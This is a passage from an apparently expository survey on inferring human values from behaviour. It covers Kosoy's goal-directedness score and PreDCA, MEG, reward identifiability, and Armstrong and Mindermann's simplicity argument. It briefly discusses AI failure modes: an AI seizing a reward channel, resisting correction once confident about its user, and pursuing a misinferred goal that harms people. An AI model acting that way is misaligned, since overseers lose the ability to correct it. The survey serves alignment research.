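One reader objected that the margin can never be large, because any policy can be turned into a function that rewards following it, using only a few extra bits. Any way of compressing that function would also compress the policy, so the policy could never be much more complex than the function. Kosoy replied that this is true only of functions constructed this way, and that her definition rejects them for that reason. She is right, because a function that rewards checkmate doesn't contain instructions for achieving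 it.

Kosoy's complexity measure, C, counts program length as well as the time and memory needed to run the policy and to produce it in the first place, as in training. If C counted only program length, no policy with a computable goal and computable beliefs could have a large g, because "the best policy for U, given ζ" is itself a description of a policy and is barely longer than the descriptions of U and ζ. C uses the logarithm of the times, so searching through every string of n bits adds about as much to C as writing n bits into the program. A chess program that tries every continuation therefore counts as complex.

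Kosoy later realised that program length alone can work after all, because the universal simplicity prior isn't computable. A policy that is optimal for uncomputable beliefs may have no program, and if no program can match it, g is infinite. She also conjectured that a high enough g would make the person's goal and beliefs well defined, contrary to Mindermann and Armstrong's argument about simplicity. She came to think that her formal statement of this conjecture was false.

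### Comparing the person with random policies

A later form of the score, which *Finding Goals in the World Model* takes from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, replaces the simplest rival policy with a random one:

g(π | U) = −log₂ Pr[ V(π′) ≥ V(π) ],

where V is the expected utility under U, and π′ is a policy drawn at random from some reference distribution. If one random policy in eight does at least as well as the person, g is 3 bits. The proposal combines the score with a simplicity prior and weights each utility function by

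P(U | π) ∝ 2^(g(π | U)) · 2^(−K(U)) = 2^(g(π | U) − K(U)).

This is Bayes' rule with 2^g in place of the likelihood. It follows from assuming that people are more likely to have policies that serve their goals well, with each extra bit of g doubling the probability. The method still makes an assumption about human choice, though a less detailed one than the Boltzmann rule.

In the swapped version of the two-box example, the apple moves to the right-hand box for the third round. There are eight possible sequences of choices, and we assume a random policy is equally likely to produce each one.

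| Candidate | Points for the person | Sequences that do at least as well | g | K | 2^(g − K) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U1, "apple" | 3 | 1 of 8 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0.8 |
| U2, "biscuit" | 0 | 8 of 8 | 0 | 2 | ¼ | 0.1 |
| U3, "left box" | 2 | 4 of 8 | 1 | 3 | ¼ | 0.1 |

The Boltzmann rule, with a probability of 0.8 for the preferred option, gives 0.88, 0.01 and 0.11 for the same record. The results differ mainly for "biscuit", because avoiding the biscuit three times is strong evidence against that goal under the Boltzmann rule, but g can't fall below zero, so "biscuit" keeps the weight from its short description. In the fixed version, "apple" and "left box" both score 3 bits, so only the prior separates them, as before.

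*Finding Goals in the World Model* predicts that the formula will give irrational people a lower g rather than utility functions with odd exceptions. The margin can be narrow. Suppose the person now chooses in ten rounds, taking the biscuit in round seven and the apple in the other nine. Of the 1,024 possible sequences, 11 contain at least nine apples, so "apple" scores about 6.5 bits. "Apple, except in round seven" scores 10 bits, 3.5 more. But specifying which round is the exception takes 3.3 bits, and saying that there is an exception at all takes a few more, so plain "apple" wins by only those few bits.

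A systematic error can lead the AI to infer the wrong goal. Suppose the boxes are closed, the labels are wrong every seventh round, and the person trusts the labels for 70 rounds. "Apple" now scores about 31 bits, while "apple, but the biscuit every seventh round" scores 70. The exception follows a simple pattern and might take only ten extra bits to describe, so the AI would conclude that the person likes an occasional biscuit. Kosoy's original definition can do better because it also fits the person's beliefs. Using it, the AI could attribute the same choices to a preference for apples and a false belief about the labels, although that explanation would still have to be the shorter one.

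According to the proposal itself, simplicity and g probably should not have equal weight, and experiments on simple artificial agents could help find the right balance. The proposal also suggests that the likelihood should rise with g only up to a point, because people are intelligent but not perfect.

The score also depends heavily on the reference distribution. A reader of a summary of Kosoy's work pointed out that if all sequences of actions are equally likely, the contrived utility function can again score best. Suppose someone takes the apple in 900 rounds out of 1,000, and a 200-bit program reproduces every choice, slips included. The goal "apple" scores about 535 bits and takes 2 bits to describe, for a net score of about 533. The goal "do exactly what this program does" scores 1,000 bits and takes little more than 200 to describe, for a net score of just under 800.

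Drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior fixes this. The 200-bit program then has a probability of about 2^(−200), so the contrived function scores no more than about 200 bits, which the length of its own description cancels out. But "always take the apple" is a very short program and is drawn often, so the goal "apple" also scores very little. With this distribution, behaviour is good evidence of a goal only when the goal is much easier to state than to achieve. That is true of winning at chess and probably of much of what people want from life, but not of choosing between two boxes.

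The proposal also doesn't settle which worlds to compare the policies in. If the AI uses its current beliefs about the world, the comparison might start at a moment when the person is about to die and no policy makes much difference. If it uses a simplicity prior over worlds, extremely simple and unrealistic worlds dominate the result.

### PreDCA

Kosoy built PreDCA ("precursor detection, classification and assistance"), a plan for a safe AI, around this score. The user never has to send the AI rewards or instructions, so there is no channel for the AI to seize. The AI considers hypotheses about the whole universe, works out which programs run in each, and scores each program H by g(H | U) − K(U), using the utility function U that fits it best. Without the second term, any object would count as an agent. A table, for example, would score well on a utility function that rewards being exactly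 that table, but such a function would have to be very long, so subtracting K(U) lowers the table's score.

The AI then looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by behaving differently. These include the engineer who switched it on and a cat that could have bitten through the power cable. To pick out the user, the AI could apply a rough model of human psychology and measure how quickly and completely its actions reach each agent's senses, since the user can see everything it displays. Kosoy also proposes that the AI discard any hypothesis with a precursor that is clearly not a human, an animal or an earlier AI. Such a hypothesis might describe a simulation created by a hostile agent that wants the AI to serve it.

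Finally, the AI pursues the utility function that the user had just before the AI came into existence, or some aggregate if there are several users. It has nothing to gain from changing the user's values, because later changes don't affect the function it pursues. For the same reason, the plan works only if serving people's present values allows those values to develop.

Kosoy names several weaknesses in her proposal. A hypothesis under which the engineer is certain to switch the AI on contradicts itself when the AI imagines the engineer doing otherwise, so the test for precursors gives no clear answer. She has no concrete plan for the classifier. Once the AI is confident that it has found its user, it will defer to people only as far as the inferred utility function requires, so an error in that function would be hard to correct. She also suspects that the utility function is somewhat ambiguous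 when g is finite, as it is for people, but thinks the AI could choose arbitrarily or cautiously among the possibilities.

A reader raised a further problem, which also affects the *Finding Goals* formula. One utility function might count certain chemical states in the brain as happiness, while another counts only happiness that people would endorse if they were wiser. Ordinary human behaviour probably serves both about equally well, so they have a similar g. If the first is 20 bits shorter, it gets about a million times the weight, although an AI that pursued it might keep human brains in vats and stimulate them. Observing more of ordinary life wouldn't help, because the two functions disagree mainly about situations that don't occur in it.

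More recently, Kosoy and her research group, CORAL, have worked on an approach called computational superimitation. She hopes they will eventually use it to build a superintelligent AI, but only after much more theory and tests on scaled-down models, and only if rival projects leave no time for stronger checks.

### Agents and devices

Before estimating what something wants, we might ask whether it makes sense to attribute a goal to it at all. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treats this as a comparison between explaining behaviour by a goal and explaining it by a mechanism. A desire to reach the ground would not by itself explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, and Newton's laws predict the path more simply. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go"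 is a far shorter description than a list of its numerical weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

A device, in their terms, is a rule that maps each history directly to probabilities of actions. An agent has a utility function and is "ε-greedy", which means that it takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Let M_d be the probability of the observed actions averaged over all devices, weighted by a prior, and M_g the same average over all agents. If both kinds of explanation are equally likely in advance, then

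P(agent | h) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

The choice of prior causes the same difficulty that Kosoy encountered. Adding a planning program of fixed length turns any agent into a device, so under a simplicity prior the agent explanation can never be more than a constant factor more probable than the device explanation. The speed prior has the opposite problem. It penalises devices for their computing time but does not penalise agents for planning, so almost everything may look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest doubling the penalty for the length of the utility function to compensate.

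They tested the idea by steering a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, which were the only possible goals. The devices reacted to the square in front of them and their own last move. The numbers below are the negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so lower is better and a difference of 7 means odds of about a thousand to one.

| Movement of the triangle | Device | Agent |
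|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The long detour still looks like an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. The result for the triangle that switches balloons depends on letting agents change their goals, with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. If goals are fixed, the agent's number rises to 92.1 and the triangle is classed as a device. An AI that assumed fixed goals could therefore conclude that a person who changes her mind has no goals. The wall-follower may count as a device partly because "avoid walls" wasn't on the list of goals. The experimenters chose all these paths themselves,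 and they note that a comparison with human judgements would be informative.

The method has a flaw as a way to estimate values. Orseau and colleagues average over every ε from 0 to 1, and an ε of 1 describes someone who never takes the best action. In the two-box example, where there are only two options, three apples in a row have a probability of ¼ under both "apple" and "biscuit", because the person may be someone who wants biscuits and always fails. Restricting ε to values below one half would remove the tie. The problem is milder on the grid, where there are usually several wrong moves and constant failure doesn't determine which one the agent makes.

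### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but treats goal-directedness as a matter of degree instead of a choice between two labels. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we predict a policy's behaviour by supposing that it pursues a utility function U than by supposing that it acts at random.

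The supposition should add as little as possible beyond the goal. For each level of expected utility that a policy could reach, they therefore take the most random policy that reaches it, the one with maximum entropy. In a Markov decision process, these policies resemble the Boltzmann rule, except that they take account of randomness in later choices too. There is one such policy π_β for each value of the reliability parameter β. The score uses whichever β gives the best predictions:

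MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the decisions, and E_π is the average over the behaviour of π.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best-fitting π_β also does so with probability 0.8, giving the mouse's moves an average log probability of −0.50. A coin toss gives −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. Doubling the utility of cheese doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same predictions. If the mouse's moves had no effect on whether it got the cheese, the score would be zero.

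β can also be negative, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could fix this by giving a minus sign to any policy that does worse than chance. An AI that estimates values would need this correction, since without it "apple" and "biscuit" tie once again.

When the utility function is unknown, the measure takes the highest score over a class of functions. If that class included functions of the agent's own actions, the contrived function would again score highest, because every policy that never randomises is perfectly goal-directed towards doing what it does. MacDermott and colleagues exclude it by letting the functions depend only on chosen variables, such as the states of the environment, rather than by penalising complexity. In the two-box example, a function of the food alone can't express a preference for the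 left box, so the choice of variables rules out that goal in advance, even if the agent has it. The score can be misleadingly low if the chosen variables leave out what the agent wants, so MacDermott and colleagues treat it only as evidence.

They also prove that if a decision affects a later outcome only through some intermediate variables, the policy looks at least as goal-directed towards those variables as towards the outcome. An agent with plans for next week will therefore also seem to care about the state of the world tomorrow. This helps detect goals without looking far ahead, but makes it harder to tell what someone values for its own sake. For example, a person who works only to support a family will look at least as devoted to the pay as to the family.

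The experiments took place in CliffWorld, a 4 × 10 grid where the agent must reach a corner without being blown off a cliff. The goal square gives 10 points, a cliff square takes away 10 and every other square takes away 1. The first experiment used policies that ignored the best action with probability ε. As ε rose from 0.1 to 0.9, MEG for the true reward function fell from 2.4 to almost zero. A neural network trained to find the highest-scoring utility function over states produced one that scored 26.1 at ε = 0.1, more than ten times the score of the true one. This is probably because random slips beside a cliff are heavily penalised, and an agent that follows π_β rarely makes mistakes with large penalties.

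In the second experiment, the policies were optimal, but the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Squares in the goal region | MEG for the true reward function | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The best score should never be below the true one, but in the first row it is, so the search can miss the maximum. In the other rows, the agent goes to the nearest part of the goal region, and a function that rewards only that part scores higher than the true function because fewer policies do well on it. This is not a defect for MacDermott and colleagues, who want to measure how strongly a policy pursues some goal rather than identify which goal it has.

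Kosoy's score also favours goals that are too narrow, which is a serious bias when estimating values. Suppose a person who likes all fruit equally can choose between an apple, a pear and a biscuit, and takes the apple three times because it is nearest. Of the 27 possible sequences of choices, one gets as many apples as the person's did, and eight get as much fruit. "Apple" therefore scores 3 bits more than "fruit", and the gap grows by another bit each time the person takes the apple again. A simplicity prior could outweigh this only if "fruit" had a much shorter description than "apple", and even then only for a limited number of rounds. To correct the mistake, the AI would have to see what the person does when the pear is nearer.

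## Why the same behaviour fits many values

An AI can find out whether someone wants apples or fruit in general by putting a pear closer to them than an apple and seeing which they take. Some questions about a person's values have no such test, because the rival answers predict the same behaviour in every situation. The problem of identifiability is whether unlimited data would single out the true reward function, or at least a group of equivalent ones. Some ambiguity remains even if the AI knows that the person chooses perfectly. If it doesn't know how well the person chooses, it may be unable to tell what they want from what they want to avoid.

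### Ambiguity about a rational person

If every outcome has the same reward, every policy is optimal, so any behaviour is compatible with complete indifference. Adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change which policy is best, and neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) compare multiplying rewards to counting in cents instead of dollars. They convert every non-constant reward function to a standard form with a lowest reward of 0 and a highest of 1. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) become (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1).

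Potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, is less obvious. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for a step from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The person gains the discounted potential of a state on entering it and loses the potential on leaving. Over a whole course of events, these gains and losses cancel except for the potential of the starting state, which no choice can affect.

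Suppose a person at a desk can walk through a corridor to a kitchen, where an apple worth 10 ends the trip, and γ is 0.9. The corridor has a potential of 5, and the desk and kitchen have a potential of 0. Under the new rewards, entering the corridor earns 0.9 · 5 = 4.5 and going on to the kitchen earns 10 − 5 = 5. The whole walk is worth 4.5 + 0.9 · 5 = 9, which equals its original value of 0.9 · 10. Walking into the corridor and back is worth 4.5 − 0.9 · 5 = 0, as it was before. Someone who only wants the apple therefore behaves exactly like someone who also enjoys entering the corridor and dislikes leaving it. The room that gave 900 points on entry and took away 1,000 on exit was another case of shaping, with a potential of 1,000.

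Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out how much freedom this leaves. They consider people who follow a version of the Boltzmann rule that allows for randomness in later choices too. Take any policy π that gives every action some probability, and any function v(s). Exactly one reward function then makes π the person's policy and v(s) the value to them of being in state s:

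f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′),

where the sum runs over the next states s′, and λ measures the randomness of the person's choices and corresponds to 1/β. The policy puts no constraint on v. With 10 states and 4 actions, for instance, the reward function consists of 40 unknown numbers. The four probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy supplies only 30 independent numbers and leaves 10 free, one for each state.

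A better estimation method wouldn't help because, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains, the records have the same distribution under all these reward functions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to much more general sets of states and actions. The ambiguity grows if the AI also has to infer the person's discount factor and beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that an observer who already knows the rewards can sometimes infer the beliefs, as with a server in a game who gets 1 for winning and 0 for losing. For human values in general, the rewards are what the AI has to estimate.

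### What each kind of data leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares sources of data by which changes to a reward function would leave the data the same. Two reward functions belong to the same group if they would produce identical data, and one source is less ambiguous than another if it divides the functions into finer groups. The comparison assumes unlimited data and a correct model of how the person chooses.

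Like shaping and scaling, redistribution changes rewards without changing behaviour. It changes the rewards of an action's possible results but keeps their average the same. Suppose a machine gives an apple or a biscuit with equal probability. Someone who values the apple at 1 and the biscuit at 0 has the same reason to use the machine as someone with the opposite values, because each use is worth ½ on average to both of them. The AI learns only the average reward of an action, so it can't tell these two people apart from their use of the machine. Redistribution also includes giving any reward to a result that never happens.

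| What the AI observes | What remains open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The probability of every action under the Boltzmann rule, with β known | Shaping and redistribution |
| The exact total reward of every possible course of events | Shaping with a potential of 0 in all starting states, and the rewards of steps that can't occur |
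| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of events | Shaping with equal potentials in all starting states, and the rewards of steps that can't occur |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of courses of events | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of parts of courses of events | The scale, sometimes much more, and the rewards of impossible steps |

Someone who always chooses the option she values most reveals less about her values than someone who sometimes makes mistakes. If she always chooses an apple over a biscuit or a pear, the AI learns nothing about how much more she values the apple than either alternative. If she chooses the apple over the biscuit 80% of the time and over the pear 60% of the time, the Boltzmann rule implies that the first difference in value is more than three times the second. But this inference works only if her mistakes follow the assumed formula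 exactly, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise don't carry this information.

Records of the path a perfect chooser actually takes fit even more possible values than the data in the first row of the table, because they don't show what the person would do in places they never visit. Combining two sources helps if each rules out values that the other doesn't. However, Skalse and colleagues find that most sources have similar ambiguities within a single environment, and suggest using data from several environments instead.

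### Watching the person in other environments

Swapping the boxes distinguished an apple-lover from someone who preferred the left box. Amin and Singh study how much such experiments can reveal. They separate representational ambiguity, which comes from the choice of scale and the constant, from experimental ambiguity, which further observations could remove. In one of their examples, someone always takes a shortest route to a place x. The person may care only about x, or they may also like a place y that lies on some of the shortest routes. An experimenter can test this by building walls that leave x 11 steps away and y only 4. If the person then stops at y, the AI learns that y has value to them and roughly how much.

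If the AI can design any environment, it can do this systematically. It first puts the states into pairs and lets the person either stay in one state of a pair or move to the other. Each experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. The AI finds the worst state in the same way. For each remaining state, it offers a choice between staying there for certain and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best one otherwise. The value of α at which the person is indifferent shows where that state lies between the two extremes.

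The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. For 1,000 states and an error of 0.01, about 27 are enough: 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to adjust the gambles. After these, only the scale of the values, the constant added to them and whether the person is completely indifferent remain unknown.

Real experimenters can't rearrange the world so freely, so Amin and Singh also tested 10 × 10 mazes in which the AI could only place walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had 0. The best of many estimates from a single maze still had an error of more than 5 in its worst square. They report good results from choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. But if no single maze can rule out many, the AI needs a person who will walk through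 a series of them.

Cao and colleagues prove that, for the noisy people in their model, behaviour in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant. Behaviour under two different discount factors in the same environment does too. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that observing one person in an environment that changes over time could serve the same purpose as observing two people in different environments. The choice of environment also matters. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example of two grids with the same features in different layouts, where a reward function learned in the first grid works in the second, but not the other way round.

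Whether a second environment can rule out shaping depends on the inputs to the reward function. Cao and colleagues let rewards depend on the state and the action. In the apple example, the person who likes the corridor would then get 4.5 points for getting up from the desk. If someone locked the door, this person would keep getting up for the points, while someone who only wanted the apple would have no reason to. But if rewards also depend on where the action leads, the person gets the 4.5 points only by reaching the corridor. The two people then behave alike however the building changes, as long as they have the assumed discount factor. This ambiguity is harmless if an AI only needs to find the best policy for them.

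Redistribution can do more damage. If the machine starts giving apples nine times in ten, each use is worth 0.9 to the apple-lover and 0.1 to the biscuit-lover, although nothing in the earlier record distinguishes them. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the effects of actions change, a reward function that fits the old environment perfectly can assign any average reward in the new one. Their result assumes that rewards can depend on the result of an action, as human values seem to.

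Games between several players raise the same difficulty. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) shows that a fixed pair of policies may not determine a player's rewards well enough to predict how that player would respond to others. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that an assistance game in a single environment doesn't remove the ambiguity either, and suggests combining such games with a series of tasks.

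### When the AI doesn't know how rational the person is

Everything so far assumes that the AI knows how the person's rewards lead to choices. If it doesn't, it can't use choices to distinguish an apple-lover who picks the preferred food 80% of the time from a biscuit-lover who picks the preferred food only 20% of the time. Both take the apple with a probability of 0.8 in each round of the two-box example. Under the Boltzmann rule, the apple-lover has a β of 1.39 and the biscuit-lover a β of −1.39. Three apples in a row have a probability of 0.512 for both. More rounds or swapped boxes can't change the odds, because both people respond to every arrangement in the same way. Yet a helpful AI should give apples to the apple-lover and biscuits to the biscuit-lover.

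*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how general this problem is. It represents a person as a pair (p, R), where the planner p turns the reward function R into the policy p(R). In its setup, the AI knows the whole policy π, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so it has nothing more to learn from watching. The AI must still find the right pair among all those for which p(R) = π.

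Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function, some planner maps the reward function to π. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always return π. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. In the general estimator, which sums over planners, the inference from behaviour to reward function depends entirely on the prior probabilities of the planners.

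An AI that knows nothing about the reward function can't avoid the risk of a large loss either. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues that every policy has a regret of at least half the maximum for some reward function. For a reward function R, let M be the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the worst. Any policy's regret under R and its regret under the negative, −R, add up to M, so one of them is at least M/2. In one round of the two-box example, an AI that has to hand over one of the foods can do no better than toss a coin, which loses half a point on average under either preference.

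In physics, the choice between theories with identical predictions makes no practical difference. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later essay by Armstrong, imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires, and engineers could use it just as well. But two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behaviour and still imply that an AI should do opposite things. A commenter gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day and never takes heroin. On one account, drinking the coffee is a mistake, so the AI should help the person give it up. On another, avoiding heroin is the mistake, since the person would want more after trying it.

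### Why a simplicity prior doesn't help

The one-line proof uses a contrived planner, and a simplicity prior is the usual way to exclude contrived hypotheses. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a simplicity prior fails here. They describe three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs that reproduce any policy. The last column of the table below adds what an AI would aim for if it adopted each reward function.

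| Planner | Reward function | The AI's aim |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward function and returns π | 0 for everything | None |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Keep the person acting exactly as they do now |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Stop the person from acting as they do now |

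A short instruction (apply p to R) recovers the policy from any pair that fits the behaviour, so no such pair can have a much shorter description than the policy. Each of the three pairs in the table consists of the policy and a few fixed instructions, so its description is hardly longer than the policy's. All three descriptions are therefore within a small constant of the shortest possible for a pair that fits the behaviour.

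The true pair of planner p and reward function R also has an opposite of nearly the same length. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of its reward function and then does what p does. If (p, R) fits the behaviour, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel. Adding them takes only a few bits, and a rule for finding the highest number is no shorter than one for finding the lowest. Favouring simpler pairs therefore can't reliably separate a person's values from their exact opposite.

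The last step is Armstrong and Mindermann's conjecture that the true pair is longer than the degenerate ones, which they support with three observations. First, a reasonable account of a person has to specify the size of every bias. In one study, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, judgements of rationality vary between cultures, and people disagree even about what is rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. An account that reflects one set of judgements therefore contains information that the policy doesn't. Third, nobody has found a simple procedure that turns a policy into a reasonable pair, despite centuries of work on human rationality.

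If the true pair takes 100 more bits to describe than a degenerate one, the simplicity prior makes the degenerate pair about 10³⁰ times more probable. The first two observations make a gap of this size plausible, but past failure is weak evidence that no simple procedure exists. The opposite pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true, because even if the true pair were among the shortest, its opposite would be too.

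The argument depends on the programming language, since a language could encode the true pair as a single 0, though designing one would require already knowing that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that basic operations, such as reversing a sign, have short programs. Penalising computing time, as the speed prior does, doesn't help, because a planner that ignores its rewards runs as fast as the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. This excludes the three pairs in the table, but it allows mixtures that use one degenerate pair in some situations and another elsewhere.

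### More data and more computing power

Paul Christiano's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* considers whether an AI with enough data and computing power could get around these results. It discusses a plan to observe what a user says and does, infer the user's preferences and act on them. Christiano sees advantages in the plan, because researchers can already build and test such systems. The "easy" version of the problem gives the AI unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour.

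According to Christiano, it remains hard to find a better policy than the one the AI is learning from. With a complete record of a person's behaviour, an AI could imitate the person perfectly, including every error. To do better, it must know which of the person's actions were errors, and the record doesn't contain that information.

Christiano's argument rejects the premise that the difficulty comes from limited evidence. This doesn't undermine Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, since they also give the AI the complete policy. It makes their conclusion more robust, because the difficulty Christiano describes doesn't depend on the length of any description and would remain even if their conjecture were false.

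### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann propose that an AI should use normative assumptions as well as observation and simplicity. These assumptions favour some pairs of planner and reward function over others that predict the same behaviour. People seem to make such assumptions all the time. *Normative assumptions*, an essay by Armstrong, notes that almost everyone regards the effect of irrelevant numbers on prices as a bias rather than something people value. People can't have learned this from behaviour alone, so they must share some prior beliefs about what counts as a mistake. Shah and colleagues also relied on normative assumptions to learn a planner from data, such as the assumption that the person is close to optimal.

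The essay's main example of an assumption is that expressions of regret are accurate. Suppose the person in the two-box example usually takes the apple, and says "I wish I'd taken the other one" whenever they end up with the biscuit. If the AI trusts these statements, it can rule out the biscuit-lover who usually fails. Without this assumption, the statements are just more behaviour, and a biscuit-lover who also says the opposite of what they feel would fit equally well.

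Once the AI treats a person's regret as evidence of what they value, simplicity again helps it choose between explanations. The person might still be rational about one kind of decision and systematically wrong about another, but a planner with many such exceptions takes longer to describe. If the person's actions keep agreeing with what they say they want, the simplest remaining explanation is that they are mostly rational.

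The assumption is plausible for the smoker who wishes to quit, but not for everyone. Hibbard's example of men who defended choices they had never made shows that people can sincerely misreport their preferences. *Normative assumptions* suggests asking people when their regret is genuine, or looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. A later essay in the series extends the idea from regret to whatever people say about their values. Each extension gives the AI more evidence, but also more statements that could be wrong.

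Armstrong holds that normative assumptions are neither correct nor incorrect in themselves, and that we should judge them by whether they define human reward well. A reader objected that this assumes there are no moral facts. The objection may be right, but the technical problem would remain, because an AI couldn't infer moral facts from a person's behaviour either, and its designers would still have to supply them in some form.

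The essay *Normative assumptions need not be complex* argues that a simple assumption can single out a very complicated reward function. This is encouraging, because designers wouldn't have to write out human values by hand. It also limits how far the conjecture about length can be true, because if a 200-bit assumption is enough to identify the true pair given the policy, the true pair can be at most about 200 bits longer than the policy. A simplicity prior could still favour the degenerate pairs by a factor of 2^200, so the AI would still need the assumption.

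### Looking inside the person

The theorems represent a person only as a policy. Someone who rejects this premise can look for evidence in the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice plays poker against Bob. Only four tens can beat her hand, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the player with the better hand takes the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens. Her reward function in the second case is the negative of the one in the first.

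If Alice were a program, we could check whether her decision used the cards or Bob's manner. But we would first have to know that the variable labelled "cards" really represented the cards. A human brain has no such labels, so this approach runs into the pointers problem. We could also watch Alice when she knows what Bob holds. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that this would work in practice, but they say it would work only because we already assume so much about how people pursue their goals.

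Armstrong's later research agenda makes more use of what goes on inside people's minds. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes an AI that would collect simple preferences of the form "A is better than B", each with the mental model the person was using at the time. The AI would then combine these preferences into a utility function over whole histories, starting with the person's preferences about their own preferences. The result depends on the rules for combining them, which are also normative assumptions.

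### Kosoy's uniqueness conjecture

Kosoy rejects the premise that every planner is a serious candidate. None of the degenerate pairs scores high on g, her measure of goal-directed intelligence. If all rewards are zero, every policy does equally well, so a trivial policy does as well as the person's. She designed the measure to exclude contrived reward functions, such as one that rewards whatever the person does. The opposite pair also scores low, because someone who serves a goal well does badly by the opposite goal, and a very simple policy would do at least as well.

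She conjectures that a high enough g makes a person's goals and beliefs well defined in the following sense. If a policy has a high enough g both for a utility function U with beliefs ζ and for another utility function with other beliefs, then a policy that is optimal for the second pair is also nearly optimal for the first. More exactly, the conjecture is that for every U and ζ of finite complexity and every permitted loss ε, there is a level of g above which the loss, measured by U under ζ, is at most ε.

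One reader objected that two different utility functions could have the same optimal policy, so the conjecture wouldn't let an AI infer U. Kosoy replied that the AI doesn't need to know U as long as it can act well according to U. If the person were already optimal, the AI could just copy them. She hoped for a result showing that an AI with more computing power could learn from people who do as well as their own limited power allows, and then do better than them. She came to doubt her formal statement of the conjecture but thought another version might be true.

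Even a corrected version would have to assume that the person is good at getting what they want, which behaviour can't confirm. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though a mild and attractive one. It rules out the biscuit-lover who fails 80% of the time by excluding anyone who fails so consistently. The conjecture also applies only to policies above some level of g, and nobody knows whether people reach that level for the values that matter most.

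In an earlier exchange, Kosoy gave the example of someone who often takes homeopathic pills but would choose conventional medicine after thinking through the evidence. She expected a good method to infer that this person wants whichever pill works. Her critic asked about a committee whose members haven't yet reached a good compromise. Its decisions serve no single set of preferences especially well, and what it should aim for depends on an agreement its members would reach only after more discussion. Sotala's addict, with two conflicting desires, may be in a similar position.

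## Games in which the human and the AI pursue the human's values together

Most of the methods so far assume that a person acts for their own purposes while an AI watches. But a person who knows that the AI is there to help has a reason to make their values easy to read. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) includes this incentive in the problem and identifies two faults in plain inverse reinforcement learning. First, an AI that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted the inferred reward function would want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have some. Second, a person who makes a cup as efficiently as possible teaches the AI very little, because they never show it where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the heat too long.

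### The assistance game

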